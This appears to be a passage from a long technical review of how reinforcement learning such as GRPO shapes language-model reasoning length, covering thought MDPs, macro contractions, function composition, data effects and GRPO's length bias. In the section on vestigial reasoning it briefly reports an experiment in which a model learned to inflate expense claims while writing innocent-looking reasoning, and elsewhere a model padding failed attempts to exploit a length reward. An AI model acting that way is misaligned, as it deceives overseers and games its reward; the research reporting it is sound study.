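None of this explains why rewarding correct answers would make a model write more before answering. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, worked out a general condition under which it would. Model-free reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO, adjust behaviour from rewards alone, without learning to predict the results of each action.

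This account starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of an agent that moves between states by taking actions and sometimes earns a reward. It extends the MDP to a thought MDP by adding a thought state and thought actions. A thought action changes only the thought state, earns no reward, and takes up a time step. In a language model, the reasoning text serves as the thought state.

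Rewards that come later count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ for every step. Thinking always delays the reward, so Hanna and Corrado can prove that the best possible policy (the rule for choosing actions) never thinks. It simply acts correctly at once. Yet thinking can pay along the way. Let $v(s, \tau)$ be the reward that the agent can expect in situation $s$ with thought $\tau$ if it follows its current policy, and let $q(s, \tau, a)$ be what it can expect if it first takes the outside action $a$. A round of improvement will switch to a thought that leads from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ only if

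$$\gamma\, v(s, \tau') > q(s, \tau, a) \quad \text{for every outside action } a$$

The new thought must therefore put the agent in a state from which its existing policy already does better, by enough to make up for the delay.

They illustrate this with a corridor that has a goal at one end. The agent walks away from the goal in its first thought state and towards it in its second. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent starts five steps from the goal in the first state, switching to the second state and then walking has a value of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, while continuing to walk away has a value of zero. After one round of improvement, the agent therefore learns to think first. After ten rounds, it has learned to walk towards the goal in both thought states, and it stops thinking.

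Reasoning models' chains, by contrast, grew longer as training continued. The most likely reason is that the corridor agent can store the right move for every situation, while a transformer's limited depth may prevent it from answering a long calculation directly, whatever its weights.

To check whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado had 11 of them add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out. Every model did better with the partial sums, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 5% to 96%. But the researchers supplied the partial sums, which left the model only one addition to do. The test shows that the right thoughts would help these models, but not whether the models would generate those thoughts themselves.

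In their gridworld test, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid and can also output the letters A, B or C, which have no effect on the grid. The researchers first trained a small transformer to imitate a player that output A before heading for the lower right corner and B before heading for the upper left, switching between the two at random. They then rewarded the transformer for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a task it had not been given before.

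The pre-trained agent that could output letters learned this task fastest. It ended up outputting A, walking to the first corner, outputting B and walking to the second. A pre-trained agent that couldn't output letters also learned the task, but much more slowly. It apparently learned to move down two or three times to trigger its habit of heading for the lower right. Agents without pre-training never learned the task, with or without letters.

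This is a very clear example of selection. The letters were useful only because pre-training had attached a skill to each, much as "Wait" was useful in the AIME problem only because the base model could carry out the check that followed. Even the order of the letters was not entirely new, because the player the agent had imitated wandered back and forth between the two corners.

### Where the pieces came from

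Hanna and Corrado gave the gridworld agent its skills through imitation, but they leave open where such skills come from in other systems. Su suggests that in language models they grew out of implicit reasoning. Nobody has shown this directly, and neither the pass@k results nor the hybrids can distinguish skills that arose this way from habits that the base model copied from written text.

The overlap check probably needed both sources. Many textbooks demonstrate the habit of checking whether a count, such as 118 here, includes a pair twice. Solving the two equations correctly, token by token, depends on what the layers can compute in each forward pass. An experiment could separate the two sources by pre-training one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without any written checks or corrections, then giving both the same reinforcement learning. If the second model also began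 to check its work, it could not have copied the habit from its training text.

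## Second account: reinforcement learning builds new procedures

On the second account, the base model supplies only weak components, and reinforcement learning combines them into procedures that the base model would almost never produce. To test this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) generated all of their model's pre-training text and checked every step the model wrote.

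### A grammar of letter strings

The text comes from an alphabet of 20 letters and a list of rules, each of which lets the model replace one letter with a string of two or more. For example, if the rules include a → bc and c → ae, the model can expand a into bc, and bc into bae. It can also apply the rules backwards and contract bae to bc, and bc to a. No two rules produce the same string, so each contraction has only one correct result.

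The researchers pre-trained a 12-layer transformer on random chains of 5 to 50 such moves, with each move written out in full. These chains had no goal, and every move applied a single rule.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers expanded a single letter into a long string, and the model had to contract the string back to that letter. The model earned a reward of 1 if it ended on the right letter and each move started from the string that the previous move had produced. Otherwise it earned 0. The reward didn't depend on whether the moves obeyed the rules, so the model could earn it by breaking them.

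The model could write only 256 tokens per attempt. Abdulsalam and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how far the shortest solution that used one rule per move exceeded this limit. They trained the model on the three easiest groups and tested it on new problems from all five. The table shows the pre-trained model's results before reinforcement learning, with 16 problems in each group.

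| Group | Moves over the limit | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| All | | 11.25% | 17.5% |

After GRPO, the model could solve problems in the two hardest groups within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on problems that far over the limit.

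Part of this improvement came from learning what the task was. Even with 1,024 attempts, the pre-trained model failed on 6 of the 16 problems whose solutions fit within 256 tokens, probably because reaching a single letter was never the goal in its training text. But learning the task can't explain success in the other groups, where no solution that applies one rule at a time fits within that limit.

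### Folding two written steps into one

To contract bae to a, the pre-trained model had to write two moves, bae → bc and bc → a. After enough reinforcement learning, the model wrote bae → a in one move, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. The model no longer wrote the intermediate string bc, so that step had become implicit. The model also learned parallel contractions, which apply separate rules to different parts of a string at once.

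The stepwise method of Deng and colleagues also moves written steps into the model's layers, by deleting them from the training text. Here, nobody deleted steps, but on the harder problems only shortened solutions fit within the length limit and could earn a reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a much higher limit, and its responses grew longer.

At first, successful solutions consisted mostly of single-rule moves. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule moves around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common even later. By the end of training, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was drawing on a stable set of shortcuts.

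The model may have memorized bae → a as a separate item instead of working out bc internally, just as a model can store the birth year of Barack's wife without first identifying Michelle. Every macro in this grammar is a fixed string, and Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out memorization.

### Why comparing attempts beats copying successes

The researchers also trained the model with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to predict them token by token. Both methods used the same problems and sampled four attempts at each. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and GRPO overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems.

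The GRPO model wrote more valid shortcuts than the model trained by rejection fine-tuning, and fewer invalid ones, meaning shortcuts that no combination of rules allowed. More exploration doesn't explain GRPO's lead, since the model trained by rejection fine-tuning also tried many shortcuts, most of them invalid.

Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and that some kind of move appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, GRPO pushes the model towards or away from that move in proportion to

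$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

For example, suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy both successes in full, including the shortcut.

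Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, with unlimited attempts and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. A shortcut that usually fails would be rarer among the successes than among all attempts, so copying the successes would gradually reduce its use. With only four attempts per problem, however, one lucky success can teach the model such a shortcut. This explanation fits the results, but the two methods also use different update rules. Testing a version of GRPO that ignored failures would show how much comparing successes with failures contributes.

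### What pre-training has to supply

In another experiment, the researchers varied how strongly the pre-training text favoured contractions. When three expansions and one contraction were possible, the main version used the contraction 57% of the time, compared with 25% if all four moves had been equally likely. A stronger preference made contractions more common and more likely to follow one another. Models pre-trained on text with a weak preference never reliably learned macros during reinforcement learning.

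To test whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, the researchers made a text with as many contractions as one of the successful versions, but rarely several in a row. A model pre-trained on this text did about as badly as one pre-trained with no preference.

This supports part of the selection account, because pre-training determined whether reinforcement learning could produce macros. But the pre-training text contained no macros, so reinforcement learning could not have selected them ready-made. If these results also hold for web text, complete calculations should prepare a model better than the same number of steps shown in isolation.

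### Shortcuts in a pre-trained language model

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. A circuit might define g as "B XOR B" and h as "A XOR g", where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B XOR B is always false, so h equals A. Simplifying one gate at a time takes two lines, while a macro goes directly from A XOR (B XOR B) to A.

They first fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time, on problems that used meaningless tokens for the gates and new variable names each time. The model then solved 39 of 40 problems whose solutions fitted within a 128-token limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems in the four harder groups within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used a macro, and every step was valid.

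The fine-tuning examples contained none of the macros in the table. The last column covers the test circuits where each macro applied.

| Macro | Required during GRPO | Correctly applied |
|---|---|---|
| A XOR (B XOR B) → A | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| A AND (B XOR NOT B) → A | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| A OR (B XOR B) → A | No | 7 of 9 |
| (A AND B) OR A → A | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed every time, so the model hadn't just memorized strings. It also applied what it had learned to a related case that training never required. But the transfer was narrow, since the first three macros all remove a part of the circuit that is always true or always false. The last macro is a standard law in logic textbooks and was almost certainly in Qwen3-4B's pre-training data. If GRPO had mainly been drawing on logic learned in pre-training, we might expect the model to have used this law too.

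The token limit makes the improvement look larger than it is. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model could already simplify a circuit gate by gate, and with more tokens it would probably have solved many of the harder problems. GRPO taught it a shorter method.

### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names that each change a string. For example, func_16 removes repeated letters and func_15 puts each letter in angle quotes, so func_15(func_16("aab")) gives «a»«b».

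They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to apply each function from its name alone. They then trained it on either single functions or nested pairs, rewarding only the final answer. They tested it on combinations of functions that they had left out of this second stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
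| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27% |

GRPO on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. As in the letter grammar, copying successful attempts worked much worse than comparing them with failures.

Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning when they get enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern on one and two functions. On five nested functions, however, the lead of a model trained with GRPO on both single functions and pairs grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. They argue that earlier studies used problems the base model could already solve, so training gave the model little incentive to develop a new skill.

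The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 9 for 24. A model fine-tuned on the basics of Countdown scored about 17% on puzzles with three numbers. After GRPO on string functions alone, including nested pairs, it scored 35%. A model that had the string training but not the Countdown basics failed completely.

It's less clear that combining functions was new to Llama. Before GRPO on pairs, more than half of its errors on three functions came from ignoring the nesting. Llama must have seen many nested function calls in code, and fine-tuning on single functions may have taught it to stop after one. In that case, GRPO partly restored an old skill. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that nobody can tell here whether reinforcement learning amplified patterns from pre-training.

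### Where reinforcement learning fails to combine skills

Other experiments had less success. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but nearly always failed when a problem needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of combined problems in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports this explanation. Adding two-part problems to reinforcement learning raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

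But training on combined problems isn't always enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, it didn't improve, even though it could solve the parts separately.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write programs from examples of grids before and after a change, using a set of 119 basic operations. When fine-tuning covered only single operations, GRPO produced no correct two-operation programs. When fine-tuning also included two-operation programs that no single operation could replace, the models learned to write new ones. GRPO then added 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more.

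GRPO needs some successful attempts to reward, which probably explains much of this disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved many two-function problems given enough attempts, but Ma and Anand's models almost never combined two operations before they had seen examples.

String problems also give the model the functions and their order, while in grid problems it has to discover which operations to use. In Ma and Anand's tests, GRPO didn't help with programs of three or four operations, even after fine-tuning had taught the models to write shorter ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar limit in programming. Models trained by reinforcement learning could combine skills but scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. The evidence that reinforcement learning builds new procedures is therefore much stronger for carrying out a given plan than for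 finding one.

### Training for longer

Macros overtook single-rule moves only after thousands of iterations, so a short experiment would have missed the shift. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites a similar criticism from other research, that many studies of language models stop after a few hundred steps. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether more reinforcement learning could eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

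ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, argues that reinforcement learning can build new procedures. According to a summary by Abdulsalam and colleagues, prolonged training enabled the model to solve some problems that the starting model could not, even with extensive sampling.

The NVIDIA report *Scaling Up RL* (2025), whose contributors include the ProRL researchers, describes how to keep such training going. If the model's attempts become too similar, GRPO has little to compare, so the researchers sampled at a high temperature and dropped problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. They also penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. From time to time they replaced this copy with a more recent one, so that the penalty kept training stable without holding the model close to its starting point.

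Their starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on about 136,000 problems from five areas, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

The puzzle result overstates how much the model's reasoning improved. The starting model often put its answers in the wrong format, which made it fail even simple arithmetic puzzles, and training fixed this quickly. On several harder puzzle types, the model often made no meaningful progress, and the report suggests that it lacked the basic skills or background knowledge. The scores are averages over single attempts, so they can't show whether the model now solves problems that its starting version never could.

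### When the training text rarely shows the steps

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the pre-training text contains the full procedure only rarely. The task is to find the parity of 50 bits. A long answer gives the running result after each bit, while a short one gives only the final result. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training examples had long answers.

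Even after next-token training on about 10 million examples, the model failed if it always wrote its most probable token, because it then gave only short guesses. It had learned to write correct long answers, but under random sampling it produced them only a quarter of the time, as often as they appeared in the training text. The other answers were short guesses that were right half the time, so overall accuracy was 62.5% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5).

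After a first token that matches the first bit, a long answer is more probable than a short one if long answers make up more than a third of the text. A long answer begins by repeating that bit, and a short answer matches it by chance half the time. If $p$ is the share of long answers, the weights after a match are $p$ for long answers and $(1-p)/2$ for short ones, and $p$ is larger when $p > 1/3$.

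Reinforcement learning takes the model past this threshold because long answers are right more often. If the model trains only on its correct answers, the share of long ones becomes

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A 25% share of long answers rises to 40% after one round, which is above the one third needed. A 1% share passes one third after only six rounds. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after very little reinforcement learning, while the answers grew from one token to 50. In a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this recipe works efficiently unless long answers become exponentially rarer as the number of bits grows.

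The same approach worked for multiplying five-digit numbers. When a quarter of the examples included written working, accuracy when the model always chose the most probable token stayed near zero during next-token training, then rose to nearly 100% with GRPO. The approach didn't work for seven-digit numbers when only a tenth of the examples included working, because the model never learned the long procedure in the first place.

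These results show that reinforcement learning can take a model from guessing to a perfect score, but they fit the selection account better than this one, because the training text already contained the whole procedure and reinforcement learning made the model use it. On parity, copying successful answers worked about as well as GRPO in most settings, but it did much worse than GRPO in the letter grammar, where the text contained only the parts of the procedure.

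The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics with written working in only 5% of the examples. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with working in every example. Accuracy then kept rising, and the solutions grew longer and less like the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model was by then drawing on its original pre-training. If so, GRPO was still selecting from what the model had already learned, but from pre-training rather than fine-tuning.

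### Behaviour with zero probability

Defenders of the selection account reply that reinforcement learning trains a model only on what the model itself writes, so it can't reinforce a behaviour that has zero probability. Abdulsalam and colleagues credit this argument to Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*. In the models that Wu and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning also caused more questions to go from solved to unsolved, within a fixed number of attempts, than from unsolved to solved. Four of the paper's eight researchers had also worked on ProRL.

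The argument is correct, but it applies to each round of training separately. A language model gives almost every continuation some probability, and each round changes what the model is likely to write in the next. To solve a problem in the second group of the letter grammar, the model only needs to combine two moves into one macro. If it does this once by luck and earns a reward, the macro becomes more common, and the model can start to solve problems that need several macros. Training can therefore produce a complete solution to a hard problem that the base model would almost never write. If a solution needs four macros and each has a 1% chance, the base model would write all four together once in 100 million attempts.

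The parts still have to be likely enough for the model to sample them during training. During GRPO, Abdulsalam and colleagues let their model choose only among its five most probable tokens at each position, so even the macros began as continuations that already ranked fairly high. Training also has to include problems in which each small advance earns a reward. In the letter grammar, a fifth of the training problems were just one move over the limit.

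## Third account: data and the training formula produce the length

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for checking its work or starting over only if the model sometimes does these things, and how often it does them depends on its training text. The third account holds that long chains of thought come in large part from examples of such reasoning in that text, and that the training formula adds further length because it treats long and short answers differently. If so, growing responses like those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero are weak evidence that a model has learned a new skill.

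### Why Qwen improved and Llama stalled

In early 2025, researchers who tried to repeat DeepSeek's experiment on small open models mostly succeeded with Alibaba's Qwen models but struggled with Meta's Llama models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number puzzle from the string-function experiments. Both models scored low at first. Around training step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

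The researchers used another language model to look for four habits in the responses: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked, so size alone doesn't produce backtracking.

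To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits, a step they call priming. Once primed with backtracking, Llama improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen. Priming it only with solutions that reached wrong answers worked equally well, as long as they contained the right habits. But Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the priming examples had empty chains, or chains of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones, so extra tokens alone did not help.

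Countdown suits this experiment because a player can make progress by trying combinations and checking each one. Wrong examples may teach less in subjects where a model also needs facts or methods it doesn't have. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried a more general source, a collection of mathematical web pages called OpenWebMath. Checking and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from this and a similar collection. They built one training set from pages that contained the four habits and another from pages that mostly lacked them, each with 8.3 million tokens. The same Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pre-training on the first set, Llama matched Qwen's improvement under reinforcement learning, while the second set helped little. Because both sets were rewritten the same way, the format and Qwen's writing style are unlikely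 to explain the difference.

Web pages probably contain these habits because people correct one another. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched OpenWebMath for phrases typical of a model revising its reasoning. They found many matches in forum threads where several people proposed approaches and corrected errors. They suggest that long chains of thought may have originated in human dialogue, but this is only a plausible guess because forums are common in OpenWebMath.

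### Changing the text before reinforcement learning

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a mid-training stage to try to make Llama respond to reinforcement learning as Qwen does. Without that stage, GRPO lengthened Llama-3.2-3B's responses to the limit of 4,096 tokens but barely improved its scores. The model typically predicted its answer directly and then repeated itself until it reached the limit, so the thousands of tokens after the answer did nothing to help produce it.

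Llama gained much more from reinforcement learning after mid-training on 20 billion tokens of high-quality mathematical web pages. Replacing a tenth of this text with long chains of thought increased the gain substantially, while the same share of short worked solutions did not increase it. The long chains also made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden jumps in response length and drops in accuracy. Raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens made training steadier.

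Wang and colleagues then trained Llama on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web text, followed by one of three 20-billion-token datasets. In one dataset, 30% of the data was long reasoning, including solutions generated by DeepSeek's models. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset averaged 23.5% on four mathematics tests, while a model trained on short solutions averaged 25.5%. After reinforcement learning, the long-reasoning model wrote longer responses, scored slightly higher than the other two, and matched Qwen2.5-3B. Testing the models only before reinforcement learning would therefore have favoured the wrong data. Most of Llama's improvement could still come from learning more mathematics, since all three models were first trained on the same 200 billion tokens.

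Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of the model's training data. They pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. GRPO on problems in this range made the model more reliable but didn't increase the share of problems it could solve within 128 attempts. GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised that share by up to 42% on harder problems.

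They also changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skills to a new setting if simple problems from that setting had made up at least 1% of the pre-training data, but not if they had made up only 0.1%. On the hardest problems, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% with the same compute. These results support the claim that data matter, but not that length contributes nothing, because a solution counted only if its steps were correct, and problems with more operations need more steps.

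In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested the effect of reasoning data at a larger scale. They pre-trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens each. In three of them, reasoning data made up a fifth of the text. The advantage of these three grew through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, reaching 19% on expert-level tests. The version without early reasoning data did not catch up even with more intensive fine-tuning.

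Adding a small set of carefully chosen long chains to a large, varied mix of reasoning data made little immediate difference to accuracy, but it added another 4% after fine-tuning. Some of the data's benefit was also delayed with Llama. The experiment did not measure response length, so it is better evidence of where skill comes from than of why responses grow.

Akter and colleagues note that developers increasingly add reasoning data during mid-training but publish relatively little about it. A model released as a "base model" may therefore already have been trained on many long chains of thought. If it writes such chains after reinforcement learning, outsiders often can't tell how much of the behaviour was already there and only became more common.

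### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, already produced some text reflecting on its own work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave it and several other base models 500 competition questions. DeepSeek-V3-Base's answers sometimes included "Aha!", a remark that it was overthinking, or a statement that it would recheck a problem's conditions. Nearly all the other base models also produced reflective text.

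DeepSeek-R1-Zero self-reflected more often, but its responses with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. The reflection may still have been useful. A model may reflect more on problems that are hard for it, and those responses would then contain more errors even if each check helped.

Training data can also make reinforcement learning look more productive than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when it received each question without instructions, but 7.9% with the prompt format that DeepSeek had used. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pre-trained the model on questions joined directly to their answers. Reinforcement learning on suitable questions brought it to about 40% with either format. About 25 of the 32 points gained with DeepSeek's format therefore only restored performance that the format had disrupted.

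### How the formula favours long failures

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but it also divides by the length of the attempt. Leaving out the limits it places on each update, it adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} A_i \ln \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $q$ is the problem, $o_i$ is attempt $i$, and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. The weight on each token is therefore $A_i/|o_i|$, apart from the division by the number of attempts.

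Suppose two failed attempts, one 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000, both have an advantage of −1. GRPO divides the advantage by the attempt's length, so each token gets a penalty of 0.001 in the short attempt and 0.00025 in the long one. If one opening word leads to the short failure and another to the long one, GRPO pushes the first word down four times as hard, although both attempts earned the same reward. Over many updates, the model should shift towards longer failures.

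For correct attempts, the formula instead favours brief answers, so it doesn't simply reward length. With an advantage of +1, each token of the 1,000-token success gets an upward push four times as strong.

How much responses grow overall depends on the balance between these pressures. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect attempts roughly balance. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but the pressures on length cancel only if correct and incorrect attempts vary in length to a similar degree. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a later algorithm that uses the probability of a whole response.

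There is also some evidence that training on incorrect responses affects length in practice. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two simpler training methods, one that used both correct and incorrect responses and one that used only correct ones. The model trained on both wrote longer outputs, as expected from the length bias.

### What the correction changed

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a fixed number instead of the length of each attempt. If that number is 4,000, every token in a failed attempt with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.00025, whatever the attempt's length. The penalties add up to 1 over 4,000 tokens and 0.25 over 1,000. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

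When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, rewards and response lengths at first rose together in both runs. After rewards levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO made incorrect responses much shorter while keeping accuracy about the same. Results were similar for a Llama model with extra mathematical training. GRPO increased both accuracy and response length, and Dr. GRPO produced the accuracy gain without most of the extra length.

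The formula therefore explains a good part of the late growth in these small models, but not the early growth that remained after the correction. The experiment also changed two parts of the algorithm at once, so the division by length may not account for the whole difference. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reran one of its own experiments with the corrected algorithm and found the same trends in performance, which fits the view that the bias affects length more than accuracy.

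Switching to another algorithm doesn't necessarily avoid the bias. Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source versions of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, divide by response length, although the standard PPO formula doesn't. These include the versions in veRL, which Gandhi and colleagues used, and OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used, so the bias may have affected the response lengths both groups report. But the bias can't easily explain why Qwen did better than Llama under the same training.

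### Words that outlive their use

Participants in an online AI safety forum have proposed another reason for long chains, which they call vestigial reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies success. If a remark happens to appear at a higher rate in successful attempts than in failed ones, GRPO makes it more common, even if it had no effect on any answer.

By chance alone, training would discourage useless remarks about as often as it encouraged them. But the hypothesis also covers text that was once useful. Early in training, a model might need to write a step to get the right answer, and later it might learn to do that step within a forward pass. If the reward doesn't penalize length, training then does little to remove the written step, so it remains after the model stops needing it.

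The evidence is informal. In one experiment, a model learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant, and wrote reasoning before each decision. After training, the experimenter made it answer without writing any reasoning first. Most of its decisions stayed the same, and its accuracy fell slightly. In another experiment, a model learned to inflate expense claims while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the experimenter deleted that reasoning.

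Both tasks are easy enough for a model to do in one forward pass, so we can learn little from them about long mathematical solutions. Training in the expense experiment also penalised the model for writing about its plan to lie, which gave it a separate incentive to write something unrelated to its decision. A critic on the forum suspected that known examples of this came either from such training or from unfamiliar inputs.

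In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, training removed some unnecessary words. Qwen at first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without commenting on the results, and stopped when it found the right one, so its checking had become partly implicit. Dividing by length may have helped, since it favours short correct answers.

### When longer chains are useful

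Yeo and colleagues provide the best evidence that long reasoning can improve accuracy enough to justify its length. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct solutions from two models, one that wrote long chains with backtracking and one that wrote short chains. With short chains, accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off below 55%. With long chains, it passed 70% and was still rising after 3.5 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning then added more than three points to the long-chain model's accuracy and almost nothing to the short-chain model's. Because different models wrote the long and short solutions, length wasn't the only difference between them.

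When Yeo and colleagues trained long-chain models with a simple reward for correct answers, responses grew until they reached the limit of 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell because many were cut off before an answer. They stabilised training with a reward that also depended on length. It gave higher rewards to short correct answers than to long ones, and penalised short wrong answers more than long ones. Dividing by length in GRPO accidentally introduces the same preferences, so that bias isn't necessarily harmful.

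A model can exploit even this reward. With enough training, the model lengthened its failed attempts at hard problems by repeating itself, and it wrote "alternatively", a sign of trying another approach, less often. Penalising repetition made responses shorter and improved test scores. With the same number of training samples, a limit of 8,000 tokens gave better results than a limit of 4,000 or 16,000.

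Accuracy can also improve without longer responses. When Yeo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its responses first became shorter and then grew, but never exceeded their original length. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" didn't become noticeably more common. These are its scores, with the results of long-chain fine-tuning for comparison:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
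|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 77.4% | 23.3% |
| Fine-tuning on long chains | 84.0% | 24.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9% | 26.9% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 25 points, which is good evidence that a model can become more skilled without writing longer answers. The models fine-tuned on long examples scored even higher, so those examples helped Qwen in a way that reinforcement learning alone had not. The researchers suggest that the model was too small, or had seen too many short solutions, to develop long reasoning by itself.

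Cutting chains short tests more directly whether a model uses the extra text. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) did this with models that reason about which of several answers is better. Allowing longer chains consistently improved the judgements of models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the later text must have contributed something. But a cut-off also interrupts a model before it has organised its conclusion, and a model that had learned to be brief might need less room.

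Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing words such as "Wait" shortened responses without making them less accurate. They also found that inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's own choices. Both findings suggest that many of these words are dispensable, even if a check at the right moment can correct an answer.

Reinforcement learning may itself lead models to a useful reasoning length. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2025) proposes that too little reasoning underfits a problem and too much overfits it, so training approaches an optimum between them. This theory fits the steady growth in some successful runs better than it fits Llama's repetition up to the token limit.

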